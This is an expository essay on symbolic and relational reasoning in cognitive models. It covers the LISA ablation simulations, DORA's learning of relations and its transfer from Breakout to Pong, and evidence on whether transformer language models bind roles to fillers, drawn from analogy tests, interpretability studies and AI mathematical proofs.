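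### Taking LISA apart

Hummel and Heaton tested what structure mapping and multi-place relations add to LISA by removing them from the 1997 version, leaving its dynamic binding intact. To remove structure mapping, they set the learning rate for mapping connections to zero. To remove multi-place relations, they replaced each one with two separate properties that kept the same features, so larger-than (x, y) became large (x) and small (y). This gave them four architectures: binding only, binding with relations, binding with mapping, and binding with both. None could copy whole statements from one case to another.

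Each architecture had a description of something in view and a memory of one similar situation. It passed a task if the unit for the right conclusion, such as "can walk on", fired in synchrony with the right object.

In the simplest task, a cat sees a table and remembers walking on a shelf. The table and the shelf are both large and flat, so binding that property to the table is enough.

The relations task asks whether a toy that is smaller than a box can go on top of it. The memory contains a mouse that is smaller than a breadbox and could go on it, and a small fork that could not go on anything. The toy's features match the fork's better than the mouse's, so only an architecture that treats "smaller than the box" as one statement will match the toy to the mouse.

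In the mapping task, a new stick that might get termites out of a mound has the same shape as a remembered stick that worked and the same color as one that didn't. To answer correctly, LISA has to match the new stick to the one with the same shape, then retain that match when it processes color.

The last task requires both abilities. A new coffee maker has its water tank on top of the filter basket, while the remembered one has its tank at the side. The architecture has to match the two arrangements despite misleading features, then use the match to infer that water goes in the tank.

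| Task | Binding only | Relations only | Mapping only | Relations and mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on a table | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Putting a toy on a box | Failed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Choosing a stick for termites | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Using a new coffee maker | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |

Hummel and Heaton ran 16 simulations, one for each pairing of four architectures with four tasks. A seventeenth tested a second version of the binding-only architecture on the toy task. This version had relations in memory but couldn't perceive them, and it also failed. Hummel and Heaton compare it to a person with Balint's syndrome, who can see only one object at a time after damage to both parietal lobes. They predict that such patients will be unable to judge whether one unfamiliar object can be stacked on another.

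In the simulations, neither ability could replace the other in LISA. This wasn't certain beforehand, since an architecture that remembers its matches might have managed without true relations. But Hummel and Heaton designed each task to require particular abilities, so the pattern of passes partly confirms that the tasks worked as designed. It can't show that any animal lacks either ability. Hummel and Heaton suggest that bumblebees and rats may represent some relations without mapping them, and that chimpanzees using tools may map without representing relations, but call these links speculative. They leave the question open for whales, dolphins and crows.

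The evolutionary argument has also changed. Hummel and Heaton estimate that symbolic thought appeared at most about a million years ago, while multicellular life goes back roughly two billion. Hummel (2021) saw no advantage in either ability alone. The 2025 paper still attributes the delay to the need for both, but it also says that each alone appears to provide a useful approximation of symbolic thought. If so, natural selection could have favored one ability long before the other, and the need for both explains less of the delay.

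## How are relations learned, and can deep networks learn them?

Hummel and Holyoak gave LISA its relations ready-made, but people have to learn most of theirs from examples. A child never sees "larger than" by itself, only particular things in that relation, such as a dog that is larger than a cat. In *A Theory of the Discovery and Predication of Relational Concepts*, Doumas, Hummel and Sandhofer (2008) proposed that children extract relations by comparing examples. Their model, DORA (Discovery Of Relations by Analogy), does this with much the same operations that LISA uses to make analogies.

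### How DORA learns "larger than"

DORA begins with objects represented as plain lists of features. Suppose it compares a bear and a car that are both size 9. Both objects are active at once, so a feature they share gets input from both and becomes about twice as active as a feature that only one has. DORA then recruits a spare unit, which learns a strong connection to "size 9" and weaker ones to "furry" and "metal". Another unit links this new unit to the bear. DORA now has a role, being size 9, with the bear as its filler.

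The first version of a role usually includes irrelevant features, because two objects usually have more than one thing in common. If the bear and the car are both moving, "moving" becomes part of the role. DORA refines its roles by comparing them with each other, which again favors the features they share. In one simulation, it started with 160 objects, each with eight randomly chosen features besides its size. On a scale where a role connected only to size would score 1, DORA's roles averaged 0.33 after the first comparisons and 0.40 after one round of refinement.

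DORA still has to get from being size 9 to being larger than something. When it considers the bear together with a fox of size 5, a built-in comparator, adapted from JIM, turns on a "more" feature for the bear's size and a "less" feature for the fox's, and the two roles learn connections to these features. DORA then compares the bear and fox with another pair, such as a dog of size 6 and a cat of size 4. The dog's role activates the bear's, and then the cat's role activates the fox's. A newly recruited unit stays active through both steps and connects to both bindings, so it comes to represent larger-than (bear, fox).

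At first this relation means something like "size 9 is larger than size 5". Comparing it with other pairs weakens the particular sizes and preserves "more", "less" and "size". The roles can then take new fillers of any size.

DORA binds roles to fillers a little differently from LISA. Because DORA builds roles out of the features of objects, the same feature units must represent both roles and fillers. If a role and its filler fired together, it would be unclear which active features belonged to the role. DORA therefore fires them one right after the other, and their closeness in time marks the binding. To represent a lion being larger than a monkey, it fires the units for larger, lion, smaller and monkey in that order.

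This way of learning predicts a mistake that children make. Comparison can't remove an irrelevant feature that nearly every example shares. Most things that sleep have eyes, so a young learner should treat having eyes as part of sleeping, and children do tend to think that things that sleep have eyes. But any model that learns which features go together could predict the same mistake. Doumas and Hummel's *Comparison and Mapping Facilitate Relation Discovery and Predication* (2013) reports support for a more distinctive prediction, that comparing examples and mapping them onto each other helps people discover a relation.

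### From Breakout to Pong

The comparator left part of the problem unsolved because it supplied "more" and "less" ready-made. Doumas, Puebla and Martin (2018), in *Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning*, replaced it with a competition. The code for a larger size uses more units, so it wins and fires first. DORA then learns one unit that responds to winning and another that responds to losing.

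They then tested whether DORA could transfer what it learned from one video game to another. Hummel joined them on a short conference paper, *Relation learning in a neurocomputational architecture supports cross-domain transfer* (2020), and on the full study, *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization* (Doumas, Puebla and colleagues, 2022).

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle left and right along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. In Pong, the paddle moves up and down at the side of the screen, and the player tries to hit the ball past an opponent. In the 2022 study, DORA first played 250 games of Breakout with random moves and learned relations such as right-of, above and larger-than from the screens. It then played 1,000 more games to learn which moves earned points, such as moving right when the ball is to the right of the paddle.

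Next, DORA played Pong without further training. It mapped moving up in Pong to moving right in Breakout, and inferred that it should move up when the ball is above the paddle.

The researchers compared DORA with four deep networks. Two were deep Q-networks, which learn by trial and error what move will bring the most points. One worked from the screen image, and the other received the same list of objects as DORA. The third network learned from examples of correct moves. The fourth was a graph network, a type designed to process objects and the links between them.

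| System | Input | Breakout games in training | Score on Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Objects | 1,250 | Good from the first game |
| Deep Q-network | Screen image | 31,003 | 0 |
| Deep Q-network | Objects | 20,739 | 0 |
| Graph network | Objects | 10,000 | 0 |
| Network trained on correct moves | Objects | 4,002 | 0 |

The article plots DORA's Pong scores but doesn't state them. The training totals are also less certain than they look, because the 2020 version gave a different figure for the first deep Q-network, 10,000,000 games. All five systems played Breakout well. After learning Pong, the deep networks could no longer play Breakout, whereas DORA returned to it with little difficulty.

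DORA's success depended on its units firing in turn. When the researchers weakened the inhibition that maintains this timing, DORA learned no useful roles and still played Breakout poorly after 20,000 games. When they weakened it only after DORA had learned Breakout, the model failed to transfer to Pong. In another simulation, DORA learned its relations from 300 pictures of simple objects before it saw any game. It then needed only 800 games to learn Breakout, and again transferred to Pong.

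DORA had a good deal of help, though. A separate program picked out the objects and gave DORA their positions, sizes and colors. The researchers also specified which of DORA's relations mattered for the game, namely the horizontal positions of the paddle and ball and the ball's change of position. They described each move as a relation, so moving right was right-of (paddle after, paddle before). This let DORA map a move in one game to a move in the other.

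Three of the deep networks received the same objects as DORA, so its advantage did not come from better visual input. But a standard deep Q-network treats its moves as separate outputs, with nothing to connect "right" in one game with "up" in another. The study shows that explicit relations make this kind of transfer possible and that these four networks, trained on one game, did not find such relations for themselves, but it does not rule out that another deep network could. In *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards*, Puebla and Doumas (2022) later worked on one of the things DORA had been given, the choice of relevant relations, with a model they tested on the Atari games Breakout, Pong and Demon Attack.

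### What Hummel and Heaton say about transformers

The networks in that study were small and learned a single game. Today's language models are much larger networks called transformers, trained mostly on text. A transformer uses "attention" to calculate, for each word in a passage, how much information to take from each of the other words. These amounts change with every passage, so attention looks somewhat like a way of forming temporary links.

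Hummel and Heaton acknowledge that the success of transformers seems to call all their claims into question. Language models succeed at many tasks that the two had described as requiring symbolic thought, including some analogies. Hummel and Heaton also accept that attention may be similar to dynamic binding, or a substitute for it. But they point out that the attention weights depend on the training data as well as the input passage, and conclude that transformers lack the fully flexible binding that people have.

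Their main objection is that transformers don't represent roles independently of fillers. A transformer learns which things usually fill which roles, and has trouble when a request combines them in an unusual way. It can handle cases that lie between its training examples, but not cases outside them. In their view, it needs so much more training than a person because it has to see each thing in a great many combinations.

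Part of this argument is that transformers will fail at certain kinds of relational reasoning, and part is about how they differ from people. The evidence on the first part has changed a great deal since Hummel and Heaton wrote.

### The tent, the plane and the seagull

Hummel and Heaton illustrated their objection by asking three systems for a realistic picture of a tent on the wing of a plane that is parked on the wing of a seagull. The systems, all current in 2025, were ChatGPT o4-mini-high, ChatGPT o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both versions of ChatGPT tended to merge the plane with the bird. Gemini sometimes did too, and it also reversed relations and added extra parts. Hummel and Heaton write that people have no trouble imagining the scene.

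They expected particular mistakes like these to disappear once developers trained a network on a matching example, but predicted that "the class of errors will persist".

This was an informal test of how networks bind. They collected 12 images from each system for a single request, and did not ask people to draw the scene. The two versions of ChatGPT probably used the same image generator, so they may not count as separate cases. A system can also interpret the request correctly but fail to draw it.

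The prediction is also hard to refute if every success can be attributed to a matching training example. A better test is whether mistakes become rarer across many new combinations. One such test, GenEval, dates from 2023 and includes requests that specify where two objects are or which color each one has. In December 2025, Amita Kamath and colleagues reported in *GenEval 2* that image generators had improved so much that the old test was too easy. They wrote new requests that combined more elements, and the same generators did much worse on these.

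Binding errors became rare across a whole range of simple scenes, so the improvement went beyond fixing particular examples. The errors persisted in more complex scenes, as Hummel and Heaton expected. But these results predate the image generators of 2026. If the complexity that networks can handle rises steadily, that would fit a gradual improvement in binding better than a fixed inability to bind.

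### Analogies in language models

One of the first strong challenges to the claim about ability came from Holyoak, Hummel's collaborator on LISA. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave college students and GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, several kinds of analogy problems. These included filling in the missing digit in a pattern and working out what ijkl should change to if abcd changes to abce. GPT-3 did as well as the students or better on most of the problems, although nobody had trained it specifically to solve them.

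Critics suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar problems in its training text. Damian Hodel and Jevin West changed the order of the alphabet and found that GPT-3 failed on simple letter problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found in 2024 that people still did well with unfamiliar alphabets, while GPT-3 and two of its successors did much worse. One would expect this of a system that relies on familiar combinations.

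Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new problems also required counting through an unfamiliar list, which language models of the time did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run a short program to do the counting, it solved the problems about as well as people did. The failures were therefore not good evidence that the models could not reason by analogy, although GPT-4, unlike people, needed the program.

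### Looking inside the networks

Hummel and Heaton observe that nobody understands well how language models solve analogies, and that the statistics of their training text might be enough to explain it. Yukang Yang, Webb and colleagues have since examined this directly in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave language models short patterns made of random word fragments, such as one in which the third item always repeated the first. The fragments had no usual place in such a pattern, so the models could not rely on familiar pairings of role and filler.

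The team copied the activity of small parts of a network from one problem to another and recorded how the answer changed. They found that the network solves the problems in three stages. Early in the network, some attention units convert each fragment into a code for its place in the pattern, regardless of which fragment it is. Later units predict which place comes next, using only these codes. Other units then retrieve the fragment that belongs in that place.

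This is close to what Hummel says a symbol system needs: a code for the role that stays the same whatever fills it, and a way to recover the filler. The network learned it through training, without a designer building in separate roles. If networks that reason well tend to develop such codes, Hummel is right about what symbolic reasoning requires but wrong to think that transformers lack it. However, the patterns were very simple, and a position in a sequence of three is very different from a role in a relation such as *larger-than* or *knows*.

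Other work suggests that transformers bind in more than one way. Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how language models answer questions such as who loves pie after reading a list of people and the foods they love. The models relied partly on each pair's position in the list. Position became unreliable in the middle of longer lists, where the models relied more on the words themselves. This mixture is neither the fully flexible binding that Hummel and Heaton have in mind nor a store of familiar combinations. LISA's binding is also limited, because only a few bindings can take turns firing.

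### Proofs of open problems

The strongest evidence on whether deep networks can learn relations comes from mathematics, which Hummel and Heaton count among the achievements of role-based reasoning. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). The result implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no efficient way to do it. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computations that use very little memory.

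A proof of this kind depends on keeping track of which object fills which role through many statements, and a single swap can ruin it. OpenAI released a version of the Unique Games proof for Lean, a program that checks every step. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, so the system could not have found it by recombining familiar arguments in a familiar way.

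Such results show that AI has the ability, at least in mathematics, but not how the system did it. A language model can write down its intermediate steps and read them again, so some of the bindings may be written in ordinary symbols rather than held inside the network. People use paper in the same way, but they can also follow a short chain such as "x is larger than y, and y is larger than z" in their heads.

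### Do networks learn as people do?

Hummel and Heaton have a much better case on the amount of training needed. They write that a language model trains on more text than a person could read in thousands of years, whereas a child can hold an intelligent conversation by about the age of three. Children learn words from two or three examples, and people can recognize a new object from other angles and in other places after seeing it once. A system's proof of a famous conjecture doesn't narrow this gap, because it doesn't show how much training the system needed.

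The size of the gap between a network's training and a child's depends on what counts as training. A child also learns from years of seeing, hearing and handling things, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. Hummel and Heaton would accept the point about evolution, since they think animals are born with some of the abilities that networks have to learn. But a fair comparison would then have to compare a network's training with evolution and childhood combined.

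Their own models don't provide a clean comparison either. In their simulations, LISA needed only one remembered example for each inference, but it had hand-coded features and built-in binding. DORA learns more on its own, but from objects that another program has picked out. Neither model has learned relations from raw images and everyday speech, as a child does.
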